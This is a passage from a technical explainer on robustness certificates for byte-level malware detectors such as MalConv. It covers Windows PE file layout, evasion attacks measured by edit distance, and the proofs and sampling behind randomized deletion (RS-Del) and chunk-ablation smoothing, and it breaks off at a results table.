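# Deletion and chunk-ablation smoothing certificates for byte-level malware detectors

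## Byte-level malware detectors and what a robustness certificate promises

Malware detection means deciding whether a program is malicious. Antivirus software can use dynamic analysis, which runs the program in an isolated environment and records its behavior, or static analysis, which examines the file without running it. A byte-level detector is a simple static detector, a neural network that takes the file's raw bytes in order and outputs a probability that the file is malware. On unmodified files, such networks can be right about 98% of the time. But they are easy to fool, because many bytes in a program file have no effect on what the program does, and a malware author can often change the verdict from malicious to benign by altering some of them.

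Researchers have proposed many defenses against this sort of tampering in malware detection and image recognition, and others have broken many of them. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular file within a stated limit alters the detector's verdict, so even new attacks within that limit cannot break it. Two methods of producing such proofs for program files appeared in 2023. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) takes a vote over many copies of the file with random bytes deleted, and *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a vote over separate chunks of the file.

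Both methods depend on static analysis because a computer usually cannot run a program with most of its bytes missing, whereas a neural network can still classify one. Dynamic analysis is also resource-intensive, and some malware detects the test environment and hides its malicious behavior there.

### The layout of a Windows executable

Nearly all of this work concerns Microsoft Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of malware detectors, describes how these files are laid out. A file begins with a DOS header and a small stub program, both kept for compatibility with older systems. The PE header and the optional header follow, with the metadata that Windows needs to load the program. Next, the section table lists where the main contents are. These contents are divided into sections for compiled code,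 resources such as icons, and other stored data. Some files also have bytes after the last section, known as appended data or the overlay. Windows ignores them when it loads the program.

The file also has unused space inside it. Microsoft requires the size of a section's data on disk to be a multiple of a fixed unit, the file alignment. If the unit is 512 bytes and a section has 1,300 bytes of real content, the section occupies 1,536 bytes on disk, of which 236 are filler. This filler is called slack space, and one of the attacks below is named after it.

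Only the DOS header has a fixed place in a PE file. It ends in a pointer to the PE header, which can lie anywhere and points in turn to everything else, so the same program can exist as many differently arranged files. A detector that relied on particular content at a particular position would be of little use.

### MalConv

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a network designed around this difficulty. MalConv is the base classifier in both RS-Del, where it classifies each altered copy of a file, and DRSM, where it classifies each piece of a file.

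1. The network takes in the file as a sequence of byte values from 0 to 255. The design itself sets no limit on length, but memory does. Huang and colleagues cut every file off at 2,097,152 bytes, or 2 MB, and Saha and colleagues use the same limit and fill up shorter files with zeros.
2. An embedding layer replaces each byte by a short list of learned numbers, eight of them in both of those projects. The byte value serves only as an index into a table, so the network does not start from the assumption that byte 116 resembles byte 117.
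3. A convolution layer with 128 filters scans the result. Each filter examines a window of 500 bytes, computes a response, and moves on by 500 bytes, so that the windows lie side by side without overlapping. A file at the 2 MB limit has 4,194 full windows. The convolution is "gated": a second set of filters computes a number between 0 and 1 for each response, and the network multiplies the two, which lets it suppress responses that are irrelevant in context.
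4. Max pooling keeps, for each of the 128 filters, only the strongest response anywhere in the file. Whatever the length of the file, 128 numbers remain.
5. A final set of fully connected layers turns those numbers into a probability of malware. Above 0.5, the verdict is malicious.

In the fourth step, each filter contributes at most one window, so no more than 128 windows determine the verdict. Together they cover at most 64,000 bytes, or about 3% of a file at the size limit. Raff and colleagues intended this, because malicious content may be a small insertion into an otherwise ordinary program. When they averaged the responses instead of taking the maximum, the other windows obscured the few informative ones. But the design leaves the detector vulnerable to attack, because new content almost anywhere in the file can produce a stronger response and displace the one that revealed the malware.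 When Raff and colleagues traced the influential windows in 224 test files, between 58% and 61% of them were in the PE header.

The original MalConv, trained on 400,000 files, reached a balanced accuracy (which gives the malicious and benign classes equal weight) of 88.1% and 89.6% on two test sets. Later versions scored higher on different data, with 98.9% for Huang and colleagues and 98.6% for Saha and colleagues. Raff and colleagues also tried training on separate pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes. Those models reached up to 95% accuracy in training but often only 65% to 80% on new files. Most pieces of a malicious program are harmless in themselves, so a network trained to label all of them malicious ends up memorizing. Chunk voting has the same problem, though it can use far larger pieces.

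### Where attacks change a file, and by how much

An evasion attack alters a malicious file so that the detector classifies it as benign but the program still works. Published attacks alter different parts of the file, and the amount they change varies enormously. Huang and colleagues ran five of them on 500 malicious files from the Sleipnir2 collection and measured the edit distance between each original and its altered version, which is the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

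| Attack | Part of the file that changes | Median edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| HField | Fields in the PE header | 17 bytes |
| HDOS | The DOS header | 58 bytes |
| Disp | Code, displaced to another part of the file | 17.2 KB |
| Slack | Unused space and appended data | 34.7 KB |
| GAMMA | Content from benign programs, added at the end | 2.1 MB |

The largest median is more than 100,000 times the smallest and about equal to MalConv's maximum input size. Saha and colleagues also test attacks not listed here: one that only appends bytes, one that enlarges the DOS header and so shifts everything after it, and one that replaces instructions throughout the code.

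A small change to a file does not always fool the detector. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially detected malware that the detector classifies as benign after the attack. Against an undefended MalConv on the Sleipnir2 files, GAMMA succeeded 99.2% of the time. Disp succeeded 73.8% of the time and Slack 57.9% when the attacker had full access to the network's internals, the "white-box" setting. Of the two header attacks, HDOS never succeeded and HField succeeded on 0.6% of files. Resisting these two attacks is weak evidence for any defense, because the undefended network already withstands them.

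That finding may partly reflect the setting. Huang and colleagues ran the header attacks as "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker sees only the detector's scores. Saha and colleagues ran "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the network, on a MalConv trained on different data. Changes to header fields succeeded on 26.5% of files, and changes to the full DOS header succeeded on 49.5%. Small edits can therefore be effective, at least in white-box attacks.

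### Hamming distance and edit distance

A certificate needs a budget, and a budget needs a measure of how far apart two files are. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two files of equal length differ. It suits an attacker who only overwrites bytes. It fails badly once the attacker inserts one, as a file of five bytes is enough to show:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
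| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | |
| After one insertion | 10 | 99 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The files now have different lengths, so the Hamming distance between them is undefined. If we cut the second file back to five bytes, it differs from the original at positions 2, 3, 4 and 5, a distance of four. Yet the insertion only shifted the bytes after it one place to the right. In a program of a million bytes, inserting one byte near the start could produce a Hamming distance of several hundred thousand.

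Edit distance (Levenshtein distance) gives the sensible answer here, one. After the cut it is two, because the lost 50 counts as a deletion. For files of equal length, the edit distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, since each differing position needs at most one substitution. A certificate for all edits up to some number therefore also covers overwriting up to that many bytes, but the reverse does not hold. Misalignment also matters to MalConv, because its windows start at multiples of 500 bytes and an inserted byte pushes another byte across each later boundary.

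Most research on certificates developed around images and uses neither measure. It limits the numerical size of the change, such as the largest change to any pixel or the square root of the summed squared changes. This is reasonable for a photograph, because a pixel of brightness 117 looks almost the same as one of brightness 116. In the machine code of ordinary PC processors, numerically close bytes need not have similar meanings. Byte 116 begins an instruction that jumps if two values are equal, and byte 117 begins one that jumps if they are not. Huang and colleagues add that such a norm allows changes like −0.09, which are impossible for a byte, and that it can compare only sequences of the same length.

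Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Appending a megabyte of ready-made content is easy but counts as a million edits, while a few changes inside working code may take real skill. Huang and colleagues defend it as a fair proxy for effort in attacks that make many small local changes, where the distance grows roughly in step with the number of rounds. They concede that an attack like GAMMA arguably falls outside any edit-distance budget.

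### Certificates and certified accuracy

Write f(x) for the detector's verdict on a file x. A certificate of radius r for x is a guarantee that

f(x′) = f(x) for every file x′ whose distance from x is at most r.

The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the method can give this guarantee. The distance may be Hamming or edit distance, and a certificate means little unless the reader knows which. DRSM instead measures the attacker's budget as the size of a single patch, a contiguous block of bytes that the attacker overwrites.

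Checking the guarantee by brute force is impossible, because Huang and colleagues count more than 10³⁰⁸ files within 128 edits of any given file. Most of these files are not working programs, and many that do run are no longer malicious. But nobody knows how to describe the set of files that preserve the original behavior, so the certificate covers every file within the edit limit. This makes it stronger than it needs to be and harder to obtain. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the network, the method and the source of randomness, and who has unlimited computing power.

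A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but the verdict may still be wrong. For example, a detector that called every file benign would have an infinite certified radius for every file. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test files that the detector classifies correctly, and certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

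Suppose a detector classifies nine of ten test files correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Seven of the nine have a certified radius of 137 bytes, and two have a radius of 40. The tenth file also has a radius of 137, but it never counts toward certified accuracy because the detector gets it wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore 90% at 40 bytes, 70% at 100 bytes, and zero at 138 bytes.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so attacks of 138 bytes would not necessarily succeed. The proof does not cover attacks beyond the certified radius, and the detector's performance there has to be measured by experiment. A certificate of 100 edits would cover a typical header attack from the table of attacks, but a typical displacement attack makes about 170 times as many edits.

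### Smoothing as a vote

It is hard to prove much about a large neural network directly. Smoothing uses the network as a base classifier and relies on an argument that doesn't depend on its internals. The method makes many altered versions of the input, runs the base classifier on each one, and reports the majority label. The resulting detector is called the smoothed classifier. If an attacker's change can affect only a limited share of the altered versions, it can change only a limited share of the votes, so a large enough majority will survive. Because the base classifier must be able to classify damaged inputs, researchers train it on altered versions from the start.

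The two forms of smoothing in use on program files both descend from work on images by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who presented their papers at conferences in 2020. Earlier smoothing methods added random noise to every pixel. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead blanked out most of the image. From an image of d pixels they keep k at random and replace all others by a special blank symbol. If an attacker has changed ρ pixels, the chance that a random selection includes at least one of them is

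Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Whenever the selection misses all the changed pixels, the blanked copies of the original and of the attacked image are identical, and so are the network's answers. The share of votes for any class can therefore shift by Δ at most. If a class has a share p of the votes and p − Δ is above one half, it still has a majority after the attack.

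Their experiment on handwritten digits used images of 784 pixels, and the best median certificate came from keeping only 45 of them. For an attacker who changes eight pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the network has to give the same answer on roughly 88% of the blanked copies. The median certified radius was eight pixels, meaning that at least half of the test images met this threshold, and clean accuracy was around 97%.

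The exact share of the votes can't be computed, because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, too many to evaluate. The method instead takes a random sample and calculates a lower confidence bound on the true share. Huang and colleagues face the same problem with files. They use 1,000 altered copies to determine the verdict and another 4,000 to bound its share, at a confidence level of 95%. Even if all 4,000 votes agreed, the standard exact lower bound on the true share would be 99.93%, and this shortfall from 100% limits the radius that the method can certify.

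This kind of guarantee holds only with high probability, because the defender estimates the network's majority vote from random samples, which may by chance overstate the majority's share. If the bound is correct, no attack within the radius can change the true majority, so a 95% confidence level does not mean that each attack attempt has a 5% chance of success. More samples tighten the bound but take more computation. The defender can also choose a stricter confidence level, which requires more samples or reduces the radius.

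Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, removed the sampling by making a stronger assumption about the attacker, who may change pixels at will but only inside one small square. The network classifies one block or vertical band of the image at a time, and there are few enough possible positions that it can vote on every one. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 positions for a band, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches only 8 of the bands that are 4 pixels wide. In the worst case the attacker switches all 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. Because the votes are counted exactly rather than estimated, the guarantee is deterministic and has no confidence level.

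Keeping neighboring pixels together also makes them less likely to overlap the patch. In an image of 64 pixels with a 3 × 3 patch, four pixels chosen independently have a 46% chance of hitting the patch, whereas a 2 × 2 block has a 25% chance. A connected region is also easier for the network to classify than scattered pixels. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the best earlier method. These gains depend on restricting the attacker to one patch, because an attacker who scatters the same number of changes across the image can touch every band.

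DRSM applies this second scheme to files by voting over chunks of bytes instead of bands. The first scheme also has a direct counterpart, byte masking, which replaces random bytes with a blank symbol. Byte masking preserves the length of the file, just as the image scheme preserves the number of pixels, and its certificates cover only substitutions. RS-Del deletes random bytes instead, and its certificates also cover insertions and deletions.

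## How deleting random bytes yields an edit-distance guarantee

RS-Del makes each altered copy of a file by deleting each byte independently with the same probability, p_del. The remaining bytes stay in their original order with no gaps between them, and MalConv labels the result malicious or benign. RS-Del repeats this many times with new random deletions and assigns the file the majority label. Huang and colleagues first posted the method in January 2023 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

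As the proof shows, the deletion has to be severe. At a deletion probability of 99.5%, a program of one million bytes shrinks to about 5,000. Bytes that end up next to each other were about 200 bytes apart in the original, so one 500-byte MalConv window spans about 100,000 bytes of the program. The chance that a particular four-byte sequence survives whole is 0.005⁴, less than one in a billion. Huang and colleagues train MalConv on these shortened files, but keep at least 500 bytes of each one during training, enough to fill one window.

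The argument depends on two probabilities. For a file of n bytes, a particular deletion pattern that keeps k bytes has probability p_del^(n−k) × (1 − p_del)^k. The vote share μ of a verdict is the total probability of all patterns for which MalConv gives the remaining bytes that verdict.

### Why deletion also covers insertions and substitutions

Random deletion can defend against an attacker who inserts and overwrites bytes. *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Huang, Bauer and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the RS-Del paper, explains that the defender's random changes need not be of the same kind as the attacker's. The defender needs two nearby files to produce nearly the same mix of remnants, the bytes left after deletion. Deletion achieves this because it can remove the bytes in which the files differ. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues,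 2025), a later paper from the same group, adds that files within a given edit distance can have different lengths, so the random changes must also be able to alter length. Deletion can reduce a longer and a shorter file to the same remnant.

Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. Apply the same deletion pattern to the original and to the attacked file. Each altered byte disappears with probability p_del, so all r disappear together with probability p_del^r. The two remnants are then identical, and the argument for blanked-out images applies: only the other cases, with a total probability of 1 − p_del^r, can cost the verdict votes. A vote share of μ therefore falls no lower than

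μ − 1 + p_del^r.

If an attacker overwrites 100 bytes and the deletion probability is 99.5%, all 100 are deleted in 60.6% of cases. If 95% of the original file's remnants were labeled "malicious", at least 55.6% of the attacked file's remnants will be too, so the file is still classified as malicious. At a deletion probability of 90%, all 100 bytes would be deleted less than once in 30,000 attempts, which is too rarely to guarantee anything. A guarantee of useful size therefore needs a deletion probability very close to one.

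Insertions work in much the same way. If random deletion removes all r inserted bytes, which happens with probability p_del^r, the result is a random remnant of the original file. If the attacker instead deletes r bytes, random deletion must remove those same bytes from the original, which also happens with probability p_del^r.

### The proof through common subsequences

A real attack can mix all three operations, and insertions shift everything after them, so "the same deletion pattern" no longer has an obvious meaning for the two files. Huang and colleagues give it one with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of bytes that occurs in both files in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. A five-byte file is enough to show how it works:

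| | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Attacked | 10, 99, 20, 30, 77, 50 |
| Longest common subsequence | 10, 20, 30, 50 |

The attacker has inserted 99 and replaced 40 with 77. The remnant consisting of 20 and 50 can come from either file. Random deletion produces it from the original by removing three bytes and keeping two, which has probability p_del³(1 − p_del)², and from the attacked file by removing four and keeping two, which has probability p_del⁴(1 − p_del)². MalConv gives the remnant the same label in both cases. The two probabilities differ by one factor of p_del because the attacked file is one byte longer.

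The four shared bytes allow 2⁴ = 16 selections, and each can be paired in this way. Lemma 4 of the paper extends this pairing to any two files x and x̄, with a one-to-one matching (a bijection) between the deletion patterns of x that keep only shared bytes and those of x̄ that do the same. Matched patterns yield identical remnants, and their probabilities always have the ratio p_del^(|x̄|−|x|), where |x| is the length of x.

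Theorem 5 then bounds the vote share on the attacked file x̄. Let u be the number of bytes in the original file x that are not in the common subsequence.

1. A pattern that keeps any of those u bytes has no match. Such patterns have a total probability of 1 − p_del^u, and at worst they all voted for the verdict. The matched patterns still supply at least μ − 1 + p_del^u of its votes.
2. These votes carry over to the attacked file, multiplied by the ratio p_del^(|x̄|−|x|).
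3. The unmatched patterns of the attacked file might all vote the other way, so the proof counts nothing from them.

The share on the attacked file is therefore at least

p_del^(|x̄|−|x|) × (μ − 1 + p_del^u).

In the small example, u is 1 and the lengths differ by 1. With a deletion probability of 90% and a vote share of 95%, the bound is 0.9 × (0.95 − 1 + 0.9), or 76.5%.

This result concerns one particular attacked file, and a certificate must cover all of them. Suppose the attacker makes i insertions, d deletions and s substitutions. The length changes by i − d, and at most d + s bytes of the original drop out of the common subsequence, so the bound becomes

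p_del^(i−d) × (μ − 1 + p_del^(d+s)).

By Theorem 7, this is smallest for a total of r edits when all r are substitutions. A substitution removes an original byte and inserts a foreign one, yet counts as a single edit. The minimum is μ − 1 + p_del^r, the same expression as in the simple argument about overwriting. For two edits in the small example, it gives 76%, slightly below the 76.5% for the actual attack. Since substitutions are the worst case, the radius for insertions, deletions and substitutions together is the same as the radius for overwriting alone.

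### What a looser bound gives up

Most smoothing certificates use a different argument, based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter applied it to inputs with random numerical noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender assumes nothing about the network except its vote share on the original input, and looks for the base classifier with that share that loses the most votes under attack. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes this least robust classifier as voting for the verdict on altered copies that the original input produces often and the attacked input produces rarely. According to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), the resulting certificate is the tightest possible from the vote share alone.

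Guang-He Lee and colleagues adapted the argument to discrete data in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). For each possible altered copy, they compute the likelihood ratio, which is the copy's probability under the original input divided by its probability under the attacked one. They group copies with equal ratios, then assign the verdict's votes to the groups from the highest ratio down until the votes add up to μ.

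Under byte masking, copies fall into three groups: those that only the original file can produce, those that only the attacked file can produce, and those that both produce equally often. Deletion doesn't divide copies this way because it erases the original positions of the remaining bytes. For example, deletion can reduce the file A B A B to A B in three ways, and the probability of getting A B depends on that count. The likelihood ratio of each shortened copy therefore depends on how many ways each of the two files can produce it, and the defender would have to repeat the calculation for every attacked file within the radius. Huang and colleagues judged this infeasible and used a bound that is valid but that they did not prove tight, so some files may be safe against more edits than their certificates cover.

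How loose the bound is depends on the file. If a program contains a run of 10,000 zero bytes and the attacker adds one more, the two files produce almost the same remnants with almost the same probabilities. The vote can therefore hardly change, but the bound still counts the insertion as a full edit.

At the other extreme, the attacker might replace the file's only r bytes of value 200 with the value 201, which the original lacks. A contrived base classifier could vote "malicious" on every remnant that contains a 200 and "benign" on every remnant that contains a 201. If its votes on the other remnants bring the original's malicious share to μ, the attacked file's share is almost exactly μ − 1 + p_del^r. So no formula that uses only the vote share, the deletion probability and the number of edits can give a tighter bound that holds for every file. A larger certificate would have to depend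 on the file's contents.

Huang and colleagues also infer that RS-Del's certificates are tight or nearly so in practice by comparing them with those for byte masking, which are provably tight against substitutions. They prove that RS-Del's bound is at least as high as masking's at equal deletion and masking rates and equal vote shares. For a file of a million bytes the difference is negligible, under 0.01 percentage points for 137 changes at a rate of 99.5%. In their tests, RS-Del also certified more files than masking did. But matching a tight certificate for masking does not prove that the certificate for deletion is tight. Deletion hides the positions of the surviving bytes, which masking reveals, so a tight analysis of deletion might certify more than masking can.

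### The certified radius

Let ν be the vote share that a verdict needs in order to stand, which is one half for a simple majority. The certificate holds as long as μ − 1 + p_del^r is at least ν. Moving the other terms across gives p_del^r ≥ 1 + ν − μ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that the logarithm of p_del is negative, gives the largest whole number of edits:

r = floor( log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del ).

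The radius depends on the network only through the vote share. At a deletion probability of 99.5%, a share of 72.2% is enough to certify 50 edits, and 89.4% is enough for 100. Certifying 137 edits requires a nearly unanimous 99.7%.

Even with a unanimous vote, the certified edit distance cannot exceed log(½) / log p_del, where p_del is the probability of deleting a byte. This is roughly 0.69 divided by the probability of keeping a byte. The limit is 6 bytes at a deletion probability of 90%, 68 at 99%, 138 at 99.5% and 692 at 99.9%. Better training cannot raise it, and file length does not affect it. Huang and colleagues' AdaptDel varies the deletion probability with length, because longer texts can typically lose a larger share of their words without losing accuracy.

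A malware detector has only two labels, so any vote share that one label loses goes to the other, and a lower bound on the winning label's share is enough. With more labels, the defender also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which extends RS-Del to text classification, derives this upper bound by the same matching of deletion patterns. With two labels and exact vote shares, its radius reduces to the formula above.

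### Attackers who only insert or only delete

The general radius covers the worst mix of edits. A defender who knows that an attacker can use only one kind of edit can sometimes certify a larger radius.

An attacker who inserts r bytes leaves the original bytes unchanged. Random deletion removes all the inserted bytes with probability p_del^r, independently of which original bytes it deletes. When it does, the vote share is the same as for the original file, μ. The vote share on the attacked file is therefore at least μ × p_del^r.

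If an attacker deletes r bytes from a file, random deletion applied to the original file removes those same bytes with probability p_del^r. When it does, the remaining bytes have the same distribution as a random deletion of the attacked file. The original file's share μ therefore equals p_del^r times the attacked file's share, plus at most 1 − p_del^r from all other cases. Rearranging shows that the attacked file's share is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/p_del^r.

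Setting each bound equal to ν gives the radii below. The last column uses a deletion probability of 99.5%, a simple majority, and the 99.925% lower bound obtained from 4,000 unanimous votes.

| The attacker may | Least vote share after r edits | Certified radius, before rounding down | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make any edits | μ − 1 + p_del^r | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del | 137 |
| Only substitute | μ − 1 + p_del^r | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del | 137 |
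| Only insert | μ × p_del^r | log(ν/μ) / log p_del | 138 |
| Only delete | 1 − (1 − μ)/p_del^r | log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p_del | 1,297 |

If an attacker can insert and delete but not substitute, the radius is the smaller of the insertion-only and deletion-only radii, which is 138 in the example.

The radius for deletion is large because every remnant of a shortened file is also a possible remnant of the original. If the classifier labels all the original's remnants malicious, it also labels all the shortened file's remnants malicious, however much the attacker has cut. The formula therefore gives a share of 1 when μ is 1, and the radius is finite only because of sampling uncertainty. The deletion-only case has little practical value, since none of the five attacks that Huang and colleagues ran works by deletion alone.

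Huang and colleagues list the radii by permitted operation. Their Corollary 6 counts the edits that turn x̄ into x, where x is the file on which the votes were taken. If x is the clean original and x̄ the attacked file, these edits undo the attack. The formula for "deletion" therefore covers an attacker who inserts, and the formula for "insertion" covers an attacker who deletes.

An extreme case confirms this assignment. Suppose the original contains no byte with the value 201, and the base classifier votes "benign" on any remnant containing a 201 and "malicious" on all others. The original gets a unanimous malicious vote. After r insertions of 201, the malicious share is exactly p_del^r, which is 50.07% for 138 insertions and 49.82% for 139, so the verdict flips at the 139th. A defender who applied the paper's "insertion" formula to this attacker would wrongly certify any number of insertions.

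The labels fit if x is the file submitted to the detector. A deployed detector receives only the submitted file, so it takes its votes on that file and certifies something about the originals from which an attacker could have made it. Huang and colleagues define the certified region for text in the same way. On this reading, a unanimous vote on a submitted file guarantees the same verdict on any original to which the attacker added up to 1,297 bytes. This is consistent with the clean file's certificate, which covers only 138 insertions. If a malicious file needed 139 insertions to flip, the altered file would give at most a bare majority for "benign", so its certificate would be tiny.

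In AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues write the distance with an arrow to show its direction, because edit distance is not symmetric when an attacker may insert but not delete, or the reverse. When insertion, deletion and substitution are all allowed, the distance is symmetric, so the general radius of 137 bytes is the same whether edits are counted from the original file to the altered one or back.

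### Estimating the vote by sampling

A file of a million bytes has 2^1,000,000 deletion patterns, so computing the exact vote share is infeasible, and RS-Del estimates it in four steps.

1. It draws 1,000 random remnants, has MalConv label each of them, and takes the majority label as the provisional verdict.
2. It draws 4,000 new remnants and counts how many receive that label.
3. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on the true vote share at a significance level of 0.05.
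4. If the bound falls short of the required share ν, it abstains. Otherwise it puts the bound into the radius formula in place of μ and returns the verdict with its radius.

The second sample has to be new because using the same sample to choose the winning label and measure its share would inflate the share of a label that won by luck. For a simple majority, the winning label needs about 2,053 of the 4,000 votes to avoid abstention.

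If the true share of votes for a class is q, all 4,000 votes agree on that class with probability q^4,000. When they do all agree, the lower bound on q is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 0.05^(1/4,000), or 0.99925. At a deletion probability of 99.5%, the formula then gives log(0.50075) / log(0.995) = 137.98, which rounds down to 137 bytes.

If the vote were known to be unanimous rather than estimated from samples, the result would be 138.28, which certifies a radius of 138 bytes, one more than the sampled estimate does. Another 226 unanimous votes would recover that byte, but no number of votes could certify 139. The radius stays at 137 if up to six of the 4,000 votes dissent, and drops to 136 with a seventh.

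For any file and network, the random draws have at most a 5% chance of producing an invalid radius. This limit applies to each file separately, so in a collection of 10,000 files, up to about 500 could have an invalid radius without any sign of which ones.

The actual risk is often much smaller than the 5% limit. In the worked example, the 137-byte claim is sound as long as the true share is at least 99.68%. If the share were any lower, 4,000 unanimous votes would occur less than three times in a million. The risk approaches 5% when the estimate is just above the value that a given radius needs.

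The certificate guarantees that the true majority stays the same, but the detector estimates that majority from a sample of votes. In the worked example, the guaranteed share for the correct label after 137 worst-case edits is 50.25%. At that share, a fresh sample of 1,000 remnants would fail to show a majority for the correct label about 45% of the time, and the full procedure, with its 4,000 extra votes, would usually abstain. If the operator lets abstained files through, the attacker succeeds even though the certificate holds. Blocking those files or sending them for closer inspection avoids this.

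### Separate thresholds for malicious and benign verdicts

Attackers usually want malicious files to pass as benign and rarely want the opposite. A simple majority vote protects both verdicts equally, so half of the available robustness guards against the rarer attack. Huang and colleagues therefore let the defender set the share of votes needed to classify a file as malicious.

They give each label y a threshold η_y, and the verdict is the label with the largest p_y − η_y, where p_y is its vote share. With two labels and thresholds that add up to 1, the rule calls a file malicious when the malicious share exceeds η₁. The required share ν in the radius formula is then η₁ for malicious files and 1 − η₁ for benign ones. The following radii again assume a deletion probability of 99.5% and 4,000 unanimous votes.

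| Share of votes that makes a file malicious | Radius for a malicious file | Radius for a benign file |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 25% | 275 bytes | 57 bytes |
| 10% | 457 bytes | 20 bytes |
| 5% | 594 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 904 bytes | 1 byte |

At the 5% threshold, an attacker has to make the detector classify 95% of a malicious file's remnants as benign, rather than half. But anyone who can make it classify 5% of a benign program's remnants as malicious can trigger a false alarm, so benign verdicts have almost no protection.

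Such a low threshold would also cause many false alarms on unaltered files if nothing else changed. MalConv has its own threshold, the probability above which it labels a single remnant malicious, and Huang and colleagues readjust it each time so that the smoothed classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of benign files. As η₁ falls, MalConv's threshold has to rise. MalConv then labels some remnants of a malicious file benign, so the vote is no longer unanimous and the file's radius falls below the figure in the table. In their tests, the typical malicious file kept most of the gain in radius as η₁ fell to 5%, but gained almost nothing from lower values.

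### Deleting instructions instead of bytes

The proof does not require the elements of the sequence to be single bytes. Huang and colleagues also run RS-Del on files divided into machine instructions by Ghidra, a disassembler from the US National Security Agency. A disassembler translates machine code into readable instructions, which involves determining where each one begins and ends.

In one illustration, a stretch of code consists of the bytes 85, 139, 236, 131, 236 and 92. Ghidra disassembles them into three instructions: 85, 139 236 and 131 236 92. Byte-level deletion can remove the 92 and leave 131 236, which no longer encodes the original instruction. Instruction-level deletion removes or keeps each instruction whole. Bytes outside the code, such as those in the header, remain separate elements, though the same approach could group them into header fields or blocks of padding.

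All the formulas carry over, but the radius now counts instructions. With 4,000 unanimous votes at a deletion probability of 99.5%, the certificate covers any 137 insertions, deletions or substitutions of whole instructions. Because one instruction can occupy several bytes, that may amount to several hundred bytes of altered code. Instructions are a more natural unit for measuring attacks that rewrite code, since few attackers would replace only part of an instruction. Counting instructions doesn't help against attacks on the header or appended data, where each byte still counts as one edit.

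The certificate compares the two files as Ghidra divides them into instructions, so the larger radius in bytes is conditional. Instructions for ordinary PC processors vary in length, and a single changed byte can change where a disassembler places the next several boundaries. One byte edit may then count as several instruction edits. An instruction-level radius of 137 covers many attacks that a byte-level radius of 137 does not, but it may not include every change of 137 bytes.

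## Randomized deletion tested on Windows programs

The radius formula sets an upper limit on what RS-Del can certify, but it doesn't determine whether MalConv can still recognize malware when 99.5% of a file has been deleted. Huang and colleagues tested this on two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. The results differ enough that a figure from one collection should not be used to represent both.

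### The two datasets

Sleipnir2 partly reconstructs the collection that Al-Dujaili and colleagues used in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018). They trained detectors on lists of yes-or-no features and released hashes, which are short fingerprints that identify files, but not the programs themselves. Huang and colleagues used the hashes to retrieve the malware from VirusShare, a public repository. No similar repository exists for benign programs, so Huang and colleagues installed more than 300 software packages on a Windows 7 virtual machine and extracted the program files, which they assumed to be benign.

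VTFeed comes from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus products. An earlier project on evasion attacks sampled the service's live feed over two weeks in 2020, keeping files smaller than 5 MB. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 of the 68 products flagged it and as benign if none did. The sample excludes files flagged by 1 to 39 products, which are probably the hardest for a detector to classify.

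| Dataset | Benign files | Malicious files | Files in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 34,959 | 34,565 | 13,904 |
| VTFeed | 139,145 | 139,171 | 27,832 |

Both datasets are split randomly into training, validation and test files, so the test malware is no newer than the training malware. A detector in use has to classify programs that appeared after its training, which is usually harder.

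VTFeed's terms of use did not allow Huang and colleagues to load it onto their computing cluster. They ran the VTFeed experiments on a local server and tried only two deletion probabilities, compared with six on Sleipnir2.

Antivirus vendors tolerate very few false alarms, so the team adjusted MalConv's own threshold to make every detector wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files. They chose the threshold on the test set for the accuracy and certification experiments, and on the validation set for the attack experiments. The false alarm rate in the accuracy and certification experiments is therefore exactly 0.5% by construction. A vendor would have to fix the threshold before seeing the files, and would miss the target by some margin.

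### Clean accuracy and certified radius

The following results are for byte-level deletion with a simple majority vote.

| Dataset | Deletion probability | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Radius as a share of file size (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
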